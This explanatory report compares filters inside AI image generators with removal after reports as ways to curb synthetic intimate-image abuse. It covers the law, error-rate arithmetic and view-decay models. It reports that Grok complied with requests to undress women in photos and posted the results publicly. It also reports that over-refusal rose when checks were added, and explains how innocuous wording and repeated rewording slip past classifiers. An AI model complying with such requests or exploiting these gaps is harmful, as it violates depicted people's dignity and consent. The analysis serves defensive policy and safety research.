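# Filters in AI generators versus removal after reports in stopping intimate-image abuse

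## Where intimate-image abuse can be interrupted

Intimate-image abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual or nude images of a person without that person's consent. The image can be a real photograph or recording, or a synthetic intimate image, which software has made or altered so that an identifiable real person appears nude or sexualised. In an early wave of synthetic images in December 2017, Reddit users made dozens of nude pictures of female celebrities with a face-swap model. This took technical skill, and the results varied in quality. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how the process became easier and more reliable in the 2020s, so that anyone can now upload one photograph to a website and receive a nude version of the person within minutes. Most of the people depicted are women and girls.

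Governments and companies have two main ways of responding to intimate-image abuse. They can put filters in the AI generator to refuse the request or withhold the result, or they can have platforms remove the image after someone reports it. Comparing the two requires knowing when each one acts and who else could act at that point instead.

### From a yearbook portrait to a circulating fake

A common kind of case, presented here as a composite of what researchers and reporters have recorded, starts in a school. A student types "undress app" into a search engine and finds a nudification service, which is a website, app or bot that makes clothed photographs look nude. The student signs in with an existing Google account, ticks a box to confirm that the person in the photograph has agreed, and uploads a classmate's ordinary yearbook portrait. A few minutes later the student has a nude picture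 with the girl's face on it and sends it to friends. One of them posts it, and the girl finds out when somebody shows her. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count of about 600 affected students in nearly 90 schools around the world.

The case has four steps, and different people and firms can intervene at each.

| Step | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a tool | Model makers, sites that host models, app stores, search engines, advertising, hosting, sign-in and payment firms | Withhold or delist the tool, or cut off its traffic, infrastructure or income |
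| Getting a photograph | The person depicted, schools and others who publish portraits | Keep the portrait out of public view |
| Generating | Model makers, operators of hosted generators, police where making the image is a crime | Build in refusals and filters, investigate the user |
| Distributing | Platforms, search engines, police | Remove the image, block copies, delist pages, investigate the sharer |

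Most of the firms that help people reach a nudification tool never see an image, but the services depend on them heavily. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudification websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that 53 let users sign in with Google. Apple and Google removed dozens of nudification apps from their stores after the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted 47 in Apple's and 55 in Google's and the press reported it. In 2025, 47 US state attorneys general asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms to stop serving sellers of such tools. These measures are blunt because a payment firm, for example, can drop a whole service but cannot tell one upload from another. Dropping the service works for a site with no other purpose, but works badly for a general image generator that millions of people use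 lawfully. None of these firms can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters people can download, run on their own computers and alter.

Limiting access to photographs is the least promising way to intervene, because an abuser needs only one ordinary picture to make a fake. Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let students remove their portraits from the yearbook. This protects them a little, but it requires potential victims to withdraw.

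The model maker can act first at the generating step, by choosing the training data. Researchers found that DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app, could not produce nude images of men because its developer had trained it only on images of women. Data choices are an imperfect control, though, and Ding and colleagues point to models that could still generate child sexual abuse material after their makers had filtered the training data. The operator of a hosted generator can act next, because every request and result passes through its servers. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, there is no operator, so only the police can intervene, and they usually learn of the image after somebody has shared it.

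Search engines lead people both to the tools for making fakes and to the finished fakes. The independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches pairing the names of 100 public figures with the word "deepfake", and 99.69% of them returned a sexual deepfake site on the first page.

Generating an image and distributing it are usually separate steps, because the user receives a file and then decides what to do with it. A generator inside a social network can combine them. Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, did this in late December 2025, when users told it to undress women in photographs and it posted the results in the public comments. If the filter fails in such a design, the image is published at once, and removal can start only afterward. But the platform also has more to work with than it does when a stranger uploads a picture. It knows that a machine made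 the image, has the source photograph and the wording of the request, and can hold the result back. A joint statement representing 61 privacy authorities, described in Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about genai enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*, names image and video generation "integrated into widely accessible social media platforms" as a cause of the recent abuse.

### Harm before sharing and harm from circulation

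Intimate-image abuse does some of its harm before anyone else sees the picture. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence in itself and lists injuries to dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life, none of which depends on an audience. Someone who holds a fake can also threaten to send it out unless the victim provides money or more pictures, and the threat works because the image has not yet circulated. Ding and colleagues describe a gendered chilling effect, in which women and girls who have not yet been targeted retreat from online spaces because they fear what others could do with their photographs.

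Other harms, including damage to reputation, lost work and harassment by strangers, grow as more people see and copy the image. They also depend on who has seen it and how easily others can find it.

Removing an image after a report can reduce only the harm from further circulation. It does not delete the file on the maker's computer or undo the violation of having the image made. It may help slightly against threats, because a threat to post an image is less frightening if the victim trusts the platform to remove it quickly.

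People disagree about how much weight to give to unshared images. One could argue that a fake causes no suffering if it stays on one hard drive and the person depicted never hears about it. On that view, a filter that stops a thousand private fakes has achieved little, and the comparison between filters and removal should count only circulating images. Legislators have increasingly taken the opposite view. In the United Kingdom, creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026, whether or not anybody shares it. A practical argument for the legislators' view is that nobody can know in advance which private fakes will stay private.

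### What the picture cannot show

Whether a nude image of an adult is abusive depends on whether the person depicted consented, which the image itself doesn't show. A performer could make an image for her subscribers, and her former partner could make an identical one without her consent. Software can detect nudity and faces, and can sometimes match a face to a name, but it cannot detect consent. The designer of a filter therefore has three options: refuse every nude image of a real person, including those the person wanted; take the user's word that the person consented; or check with the person, which requires collecting identity data about her.

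*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the big nudification services' main instrument for respecting the law appears to be a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm consent. Mantzarlis describes a test of ten sites, which used a photorealistic AI-generated face to avoid undressing a real person. None of the sites rejected the picture on content grounds, and eight began undressing it without payment. Because the woman in the picture did not exist, the test does not prove that any site broke a rule about consent, which illustrates how hard such sites are to inspect. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either to see fully how the services process uploads or to have a protected way of testing them with real photographs that people donate for the purpose.

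Under the new EU rules, a person who makes a photograph public does not by doing so consent to a sexual image based on it, and labeling that image fictional does not remove the need for consent (Yokota, 2026, *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*).

Consent is irrelevant when an image shows a child. Child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, is illegal to make or hold in most countries. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that UK law forbids possessing intimate images of under-18s, whether they were made with a camera or a computer. EU legislators extend the concern to wholly synthetic material because it risks normalising sexual violence against children, a harm that does not require an identifiable victim. A CSAM filter therefore does not need to determine consent, which is not visible in an image, but it still has to judge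 age from appearance, and that judgement becomes unreliable around 18. The stricter law also makes it harder to measure how well these filters work, because a tester who succeeds in breaking one may have committed a crime.

### Filtering, removal and the matching of copies

A creation-time filter is any check inside a generator that can refuse a request or withhold its result before the user receives it. A hosted generator can run these checks in sequence. The user submits text, often with a photograph, and a prompt classifier, a model that scores the request, refuses it if the score passes a set threshold. Otherwise, the generator makes the image, and an output classifier scores it before release. The developer may also have trained the generator itself to decline such requests. A prompt classifier can miss a sexual request in innocent wording, and an output classifier can detect a nude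 body without identifying the person it is meant to show. When the filter works, nobody receives the image, including the person who requested it, and the victim does not have to do anything, but the filter only stops people who use that generator.

Notice and removal begins after an image is already circulating. Someone has to come across it, recognise the person and report it, and the platform then checks the report and takes the image down. The procedure is the same however the image was made, so it covers real photographs, the output of open-weight models and the output of generators whose filters someone has bypassed. Because it relies on someone finding the image, a picture in a private group chat can pass through a whole school before anyone who objects has seen it. The person who eventually reports it is often the victim, who must look at the picture to do so.

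Upload matching falls between generator filters and removal after reports because it blocks copies before publication but needs someone to have identified the original image first. Once a platform knows that an image is abusive, it can compute a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. It can then compare every new upload with its list of fingerprints and block any matches without another report. This is less effective against synthetic images because a user can run the generator again and get a different picture of the same woman, with a fingerprint that is not on the list.

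### What the law now requires, and of whom

Until recently, the law focused mainly on the later stages of intimate-image abuse, but EU law now also covers the generators. Regulation 2026/1744, which EU legislators adopted in July 2026, added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the file, said that victims had for too long been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image and that the EU was now stopping it "at source" (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

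Point (ba) of Article 5(1) bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio depicting a real, identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies where this is done without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular generation or manipulation. Point (bb) bans the same conduct for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), with no consent test. Its only exception applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers police investigations and, according to the preamble, testing whether a system complies with the ban.

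Read alone, point (ba) would condemn almost every capable image generator, since nearly all of them could produce such a picture for a determined user. Paragraph 1a narrows it. A provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

- the prohibited output is the system's intended purpose; or
- the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

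The standard for adequate safeguards is less settled than the article suggests. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the preamble of the European Union's regulation accepts state-of-the-art measures that "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it, without giving a number for either. Its examples include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive users. They also include procedures for receiving and acting on reports, so providers are expected to combine prevention with response even under this law, which focuses more on creation than any other in force. For systems meant to make intimate material, the preamble also calls for means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the consent of the person depicted, which is hard to reconcile with a checkbox that the uploader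 ticks.

The regulation is awkward to apply to open-weight models. Under its preamble, corrective measures must be reasonable for the system, and open-source release is one of the circumstances to consider. If a user can delete a downloaded model's safety filter with one line of code, the maker's liability could depend on whether that counts as "significant technical modification", a phrase the regulation does not define.

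The EU ban deliberately excludes cartoonish pictures, people who cannot be identified, edits that do not increase exposure (such as brightening an existing nude), and realistic images that do not show intimate parts. A picture that puts a real woman into a bikini against her will can therefore be a synthetic intimate image in the ordinary sense but fall outside the ban, and "put a bikini on her" was a typical request to Grok. Some of these limits address a concern that supporters of the ban shared. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, but insisted that it must not cover legitimate uses.

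Among users, the AI Act's prohibition applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so a student who makes such an image from a classmate's yearbook portrait falls mainly under national criminal law.

Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A specialist nudification company can be small, and one with a turnover of €5 million would face a fine of at most €350,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, alongside the AI Office, a body within the European Commission. The Commission also supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, so one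 authority oversees both the generator and the network. Draft guidelines on applying the prohibitions are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, a separate law, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services.

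US federal law applies almost entirely to the distributing step. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits sharing intimate images without consent, including synthetic ones, and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. State laws mostly punish individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them from 44 states and found only five that explicitly address technology companies, and some of those five concern platforms rather than generators. The states that regulate generators disagree about what makes one unlawful. Tennessee considers what the makers designed the tool to do, while Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a provider that lacked reasonable safeguards if someone has used its tool for a deepfake. The EU's two conditions for providers roughly combine these ideas. Minnesota added a law in May 2026 that forbids website and app owners from letting users nudify images, but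 it does not cover the underlying models.

The UK's Online Safety Act also acts mainly on sharing. It regulates services where users encounter one another's content, search services and publishers of pornography, and it requires platforms to limit illegal material and take it down. In February 2026, during its investigation of X, the regulator Ofcom said it could examine how X had handled the spread of Grok's images on the network, but could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. This is because the Act generally doesn't cover a picture that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web or showing the picture to anyone else. The Act does cover pornographic output and requires age checks to keep children from seeing it, but these checks don't protect the person depicted.

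## What error rates and delay imply for each approach

A filter in a generator can fail by letting an abusive image through or by refusing a lawful one. Removal after a report mostly fails by coming late. Simple arithmetic relates these failures to how much abuse each approach can prevent.

### Why precision falls when abuse is rare

Three ratios describe a filter's errors. Recall is the share of abusive requests that the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of permissible requests that it wrongly blocks. Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were abusive. Precision depends on the other two and also on prevalence, which is the share of all requests that are abusive. With p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

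precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a generator receives 1,000,000 requests and its filter catches 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| Prevalence | Abusive requests | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 475,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 28,500 | 1,500 | 9,700 | 74.6% |
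| 0.1% | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

The filter refuses 1% of lawful requests at either prevalence, so it blocks about as many of them at 0.1% as at 3%. But at 0.1% there is much less abuse to catch, so most of the people it stops have done nothing wrong. The harm to them depends on what the operator does next. A lawful user whose request is refused loses one picture. If the operator also suspends the account or calls the police, a precision of 8.7% means that about ten in every eleven of those actions are taken against someone who did nothing wrong.

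The filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.03% to keep its precision at 74.6% when prevalence is 0.1%. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) applies the same reasoning to a classifier for abusive accounts, which made up roughly 5% of all accounts. Accounts linked to child sexual abuse are probably orders of magnitude rarer, so a classifier would need much lower error rates to find them with comparable precision.

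The 50% row shows what a developer would see in a test with equal numbers of abusive and permissible requests, but it is a poor guide to live traffic. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how far precision can fall when the events being detected are rarer, using a detector that looks for economic announcements in stock-index futures prices. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two sets of dates when announcements were common. On a third set, where only about one date in ten had an announcement, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula predicts.

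Recall and the false positive rate carry over better from a test to real use, but only if real requests resemble the tested ones. Even in the futures data, recall was 90% on one set of dates and about two-thirds on another. A filter's recall could also drop once users learn to disguise what they want.

Low prevalence is less of a problem for removal. Someone has already picked out each reported image, so abuse should be far more common among reported images than among uploads. If half of all reports were genuine, a reviewer with the error rates in the illustration would be right in 99% of removals. Malicious reports would lower that figure.

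### Moving the threshold and adding checks

If an operator lowers a classifier's threshold for refusal, the filter catches more abuse but also blocks more lawful requests. Suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 95% to 99% and the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. At 3% prevalence, the filter catches another 1,200 abusive requests per million and wrongly blocks another 38,800 lawful ones, or about 32 for each extra catch. At 0.1% prevalence, it catches only 40 more and wrongly blocks another 39,960, or about 1,000 for each extra catch.

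Whether that is worthwhile is a value judgement, but the operator can make it explicit. If letting one abusive image through is 50 times as bad as refusing one lawful image, the operator should refuse any request with more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being abusive. A filter can then be reasonable even if nine of every ten requests it refuses are lawful. If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should refuse only requests that are more likely abusive than not.

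Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a platform that matches uploads against known images should balance precision against recall. It should consider how common intimate-image abuse is on its service, what proportion of its detections are false and how well it finds those errors. It should also record its reasoning and review the balance at least every six months. The draft sets no target for precision or recall.

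OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes several checks in ChatGPT's image generator, any one of which can block a request. Adding another such check can raise recall, but it can also raise the false positive rate, because the new check may refuse lawful requests that the others allow. If two checks make errors independently, their combined recall is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their individual recalls. Replacing r₁ and r₂ with the checks' individual false positive rates gives the combined false positive rate.

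In the 3% illustration, adding a second, identical filter brings diminishing returns because few abusive requests are left to catch. The first filter lets through 1,500 abusive requests and 960,300 lawful ones, so only 0.16% of the requests reaching the second filter are abusive. The second filter catches 1,425 of these but wrongly blocks 9,603 lawful requests. Together, the two filters have a recall of 99.75%, but the false positive rate nearly doubles and precision falls from 74.6% to 60.8%. In practice, a second filter would probably catch fewer abusive requests than this, since a request in innocent wording may get past both.

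OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a test of an added check on an earlier product. The company reran thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around its image rules. Adding refusals by the chat model to the existing prompt and output blocks raised the system's score for avoiding forbidden output from 95.5% to 97.1%, but it also raised wrongful refusals of permitted requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. These figures cover all of OpenAI's image rules, and ordinary users would probably meet fewer refusals because they aren't testing the limits. In *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of harmless and unsafe prompts, the image models that better avoided harmful content also tended to reject more harmless prompts.

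### A real detector, and the people who checked it

In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used a multimodal model, which analyses text and images together, to detect real requests for synthetic intimate images. They collected public conversations on X and ran the model on 50,041 of them, each with an image generated by Grok. The model classified each conversation by whether the user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, a precision of 57.7%.

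About 3% of the conversations were abusive by this count, so the detector's false positive rate was roughly 2.3%, more than twice the rate in the illustration. If only 0.1% of conversations were abusive, about 4% of those flagged by a detector with the same error rates would be abusive. Fontana and colleagues wanted a sensitive detector and relied on the reviewer to discard its false positives. That works for stored conversations, but a person cannot check each picture when a generator returns it within seconds.

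The detector's recall is less certain than its precision. Fontana and colleagues report a recall of 98.5% for identifying requests and 98.3% for identifying compliance, and they infer that it missed few cases. Both figures come from a sample of 200 conversations, half of them unflagged, whereas about 95% of the full set was unflagged. One miss among the sample's 100 unflagged conversations would barely change recall, but the same miss rate across all 47,398 unflagged conversations would mean about 474 missed cases and a recall of about 76%.

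To estimate properly how much abuse a detector misses, reviewers have to examine a random sample of what it did not flag. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) shows that rarer misses require larger samples. If one in 1,000 unflagged conversations were abusive, reviewers would have to read about 15,000 of them to estimate that rate to within half its value, with 95% confidence.

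People also disagree about the correct answer. Three annotators independently labelled the sample of 200. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.725 on whether the user had requested such an image and 0.736 on whether Grok had complied. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and researchers usually call values in this range "substantial". The annotators differed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the input and output showed the same person, and whether the result was intimate. In some conversations, the original image was missing.

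Fontana and colleagues had only one person review the 2,643 flagged conversations, to limit how many people saw disturbing material. Another person could have arrived at a precision somewhat above or below 57.7%. The reviewer also could not establish consent. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and counting those as permissible lowers the precision to 55.6%.

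### What a delay costs

The benefit of removal depends on how quickly an image collects its views. Let h be the half-life, the time in which a post receives half of all the views it will ever get. If views decay exponentially, half of them are still to come after one half-life, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Removal T hours after posting falls T/h half-lives into the post's life, so:

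share of views prevented = 2^(−T/h)

US law gives platforms 48 hours to act on a report, and Ofcom describes a UK requirement with the same time limit. Removal exactly 48 hours after posting would prevent 0.4% of views for an image with a half-life of 6 hours and 50% for one with a half-life of 48 hours. These two half-lives are illustrations. The other two in the table are estimates for typical posts on Instagram and YouTube, which *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) cites from an earlier investigation.

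| Half-life of views | Removed after 6 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours | After 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours (illustration) | 50% | 6.3% | 0.4% | almost 0 |
| 20 hours (Instagram) | 81% | 44% | 19% | 0.7% |
| 48 hours (illustration) | 92% | 71% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 8.8 days (YouTube) | 98% | 92% | 85% | 62% |

On faster platforms, removing an image after 48 hours is far too late. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets and found that the median tweet received half its views within 79.5 minutes. The investigation that Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimated a half-life of 24 minutes for Twitter, so the estimates differ by a factor of about three even for ordinary posts.

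The formula fits one set of real removals well. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook posts by US news publishers received 90% of their likes, comments and shares within 30 hours. An exponential curve through that point has a half-life of about 9 hours. The median removed post had been up for 21 hours, for which the formula gives a prevented share of 20%. Goldstein and colleagues estimated 21.2% by comparing the removed posts with similar ones that stayed up. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) estimated a prevented share of 24–30% for news posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian.

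For many images, though, the formula probably understates what late removal achieves. Pfeffer and colleagues found that views of some tweets decline more slowly than exponentially, and *Whose Advantage?* (2022) found that YouTube videos were usually still gaining views at the end of a 120-day window. An image that people find by searching for the victim's name could attract viewers for years.

Removal times also vary, and early removals prevent so many more views than late ones that they raise the average share prevented. If the rate of new views halves every 6 hours and removal times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 48 hours, removal prevents about 15% of views on average, compared with 0.4% if every removal takes exactly 48 hours.

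### Discovery and copies

A legal deadline covers only part of T, because it runs from the report, not from the posting. If D is the time from posting to the report and R is the platform's response time, the share of views prevented is 2^(−D/h) × 2^(−R/h). The law can improve only the second factor, by shortening R. Suppose an image has a half-life of 24 hours and the victim finds and reports it after three days. A platform that then takes 48 hours to remove it prevents 3% of the views, and one that removes it instantly prevents 12.5%.

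Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, found signs that detecting illegal posts accounts for much of the delay in removing them. Platforms report a median response time of under 24 hours after a notice, but the times from posting to removal that they submit to an EU database are much longer. For intimate images on TikTok, the expected delay is about six days. Truong and colleagues also simulated illegal posts spreading among about 10,000 accounts. Removal cut the spread by 95% or more when the average delay was under nine hours, but reduced the number of people reached by only about 60% when the average delay was one day. They assumed that illegal posts are as appealing as other posts, which may not be true of a sexual picture of a classmate.

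Some images are never reported, so removal after reports prevents none of their views. If people report a share q of the images on a platform, removal prevents q × 2^(−T/h) of all views, assuming that reported and unreported images are equally popular. For example, if people report half of the images and removal prevents 50% of the views of each reported image, it prevents 25% of all views.

Reshares can make early removal more valuable than the simple formula predicts. Schneider and Rizoiu modelled how removing a post also prevents the chain of reshares it would have started. For two political hashtags on Twitter, they estimated that removal after 24 hours would reduce harm by 13% and 29%. The simple formula would give almost zero, because typical half-lives there were only minutes. Their model assumes that the platform also removes every harmful reshare within 24 hours of its posting.

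That assumption fails when someone saves an intimate image and posts it on another site. The copy reaches a new audience, the delay before removal starts over, and somebody has to find and report the image again. Upload matching helps most here, since blocking a recognised copy before publication makes T zero and prevents all views of it on that platform.

### What a filter achieves beyond its own service

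A filter prevents an image only if the person would otherwise have made it on that service, the filter catches the request and the person does not then succeed elsewhere. Let s be the share of abuse that people would make on filtered services if those services had no filters, r the recall and d the share of blocked users who succeed with another tool. The net reduction in images is:

net reduction = s × r × (1 − d)

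Suppose people intend to make 1,000 images, with s = 0.4, r = 0.9 and d = 0.5. They would try to make 400 on filtered services. The filters would block 360, but half of the blocked users would get their picture elsewhere, leaving 180 images prevented, or 18%. Perfect recall would raise the figure only to 20%, while doubling the coverage (s = 0.8) would raise it to 36%. Once a filter is reasonably good, extending filters to more services helps much more than improving the filter.

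Recall in this formula must be the chance of stopping a person, which can be much lower than the chance of stopping one request. If a filter catches 90% of requests and a user tries five independent wordings, the chance of blocking all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Using 59% instead of 90% lowers the net reduction from 18% to about 12%. Operators can limit this loss by suspending users who keep trying, though if the filter's precision is low, they will also suspend some lawful users.

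Displacement is harder to measure. Some users go straight to a nudification service because they know that mainstream generators refuse, and an operator that counts only blocked requests will miss them. Displacement can also cancel a filter's benefit if people who move to a more permissive tool make more images there. Facebook's removal of anti-vaccine material is a loose analogy. According to *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022), engagement with anti-vaccine pages repeatedly returned to its earlier trend, and engagement in groups rose to 52% above trend on average. But those users wanted a community and a supply of posts, and someone who wants one picture of one person may give up more easily.

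Filters and removal can complement each other because they act at different steps. If filters prevent 18% of images and removal prevents 25% of the views of the rest, 61.5% of the original views remain, assuming the blocked images would have drawn about as many views each as the others.

### Which of these quantities researchers have measured

Developers have measured recall on test prompts more often than the false positive rate. According to OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, 0.52% of adversarial sexual prompts produced a forbidden image that its main model's safeguards would not have blocked. The card gives no rate of wrongful blocking, so nobody can calculate the filter's precision from it. Operators could fill the gap. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* points out that platforms can see all the activity on their own services and could sample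 it to count what they miss. Fontana and colleagues estimate prevalence in public Grok conversations, but their estimate may not hold for private requests or other generators.

The half-lives come from ordinary tweets, news posts and videos, and may not apply to intimate images, especially those that circulate in private chats. Researchers can calculate the time from posting to removal on several large platforms, but they cannot tell how much of it passed before someone first reported or detected the image, because the EU database does not record when that happened. Researchers know least about what share of abuse people would make on filtered services and what share of blocked users succeed elsewhere, because the operator that refuses a request rarely sees what the user does next. Evidence on displacement is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from changes in activity on other sites after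 a new law or the closure of a large site.

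## Laboratory tests of filters in image generators

Laboratory tests can measure two of the quantities in these calculations, recall and the false positive rate. A tester runs a fixed set of prompts or pictures through a filter and counts its errors. Hosted generators usually have several filters, and a published error rate may describe one of them or all of them together, so readers can interpret the figures only if they know what each filter examines.

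### What each check examines

Developers can make the earliest check before training, by removing sexual images or images of children from the huge collections of captioned pictures that image generators learn from. Ding and colleagues note that researchers have found pornography, non-consensual intimate images or known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in widely used collections such as LAION-5B and ImageNet. Removing only the CSAM may not be enough, because a generator can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on pictures of clothed children and naked adults may be able to produce a picture of a naked child. Child-safety groups therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual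 Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

Cleaning the training data takes a lot of computing and discards harmless pictures along with harmful ones. It also doesn't account for consent. A model that can generate nude images of adults can do so whether or not the woman depicted agrees, and removing her photographs from the training data doesn't protect her if a user can upload one.

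The developer can also train the model to refuse sexual requests, or alter it so that it loses the ability to depict certain content. SafeGen, a 2024 method that Fontana and colleagues describe, does the latter by removing the model's internal visual representations of explicit content. Lawful users, such as an artist who wants a life drawing, lose that ability too. *OVERT* excluded methods of this kind from its tests on the grounds that they are expensive and usually fix only isolated problems.

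Once the generator is running, a prompt classifier scores each request. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a typical one, a free model that accepts text or images and returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a numerical score for each category of harm. Blocking a request at this point avoids the computing needed to make the picture. Some operators now use a larger model that reasons from a written policy, which takes more time and computing. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate than such a model. If the classifier receives only text, it has no information about the person in an attached photograph.

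Checks on uploaded photographs can estimate whether the picture shows a real person, how old that person looks and whether they are already nude. They can also compare the upload with hashes of known CSAM. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes combining hash matching with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, that looks for uncatalogued CSAM. The video generator Runway uses the same combination, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. An operator can also refuse all photographs of people. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2, it restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2 system card*. Such a rule would stop most attempts to undress a classmate, but it would also stop people from editing their own portraits, because an upload check can't determine who is in the photograph or what that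 person would allow.

The output classifier scores the finished image. In its comparison of image classifiers, *SafeVision* (2025) counted a picture as unsafe if a nudity detector scored it above 0.5. An early output classifier, the Stable Diffusion safety checker, uses a model called CLIP to turn the picture into a list of numbers. It blocks the picture if those numbers are too close to the ones for a fixed set of mostly sexual concepts. An output classifier can catch nudity even when the request sounded innocent, but the operator still pays to generate the pictures it blocks. Like the other checks, it can't tell whether the person shown consented.

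Account limits are the only check based on a user's pattern of behaviour across requests. An operator can slow down, suspend or ban a user who keeps triggering the other checks, and Runway permanently bans anyone who tries to make sexual content involving children. These limits require the operator to keep records of what people ask for, and a banned user may still be able to open another account.

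### One request through the whole chain

Suppose a user uploads a company website's portrait of a colleague in a blouse and types "put her in a bikini by a pool".

| Check | What it has to work with | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Nothing about this request | The model can still produce swimwear |
| Prompt classifier, text only | The typed words | Passes, since a swimwear shop could send the same words |
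| Upload check, photograph only | A clothed adult who looks real | Passes, since there is no nudity and no match with known CSAM |
| Text and photograph together | A request to expose more of a real woman's body | First chance to recognise the request as sexualising |
| Output classifier | A woman in swimwear | Passes if the classifier looks only for nudity |
| Account limits | One request | Nothing unusual yet |

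An instruction and a photograph can each look ordinary even when the requested edit is abusive, so only a check that receives both can detect the problem. OpenAI lists such a combined analysis among the safeguards of ChatGPT Images 2.5. Fontana and colleagues argue for checking the entire conversation. In about three-quarters of the Grok conversations they confirmed as abusive, the user asked for at least two kinds of change, and many of the changes would look innocuous on their own.

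Even the combined check can't detect consent. The user could be the woman in the picture, or a retailer editing a photo of a model it hired, and a rule against every edit that exposes more of a real person's body would block their edits too.

### Tests of editing systems

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tested whether commercial image-editing systems take account of both the text and the picture. It used 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, in 11 categories of risk such as violence, hate and sexual content. It paired every picture with the same nine instructions. Three were neutral (for example, improving the image quality), three asked the system to reduce harm (for example, by blurring sensitive details) and three asked it to add or emphasise something harmful. Because every picture had the same instructions, any difference in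 how the systems handled safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures themselves.

They ran the 5,940 pairs through a Google Gemini model, an OpenAI GPT Image model and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, one hosted by Alibaba and one running on their own computers.

| Share of requests blocked | Gemini | GPT Image | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
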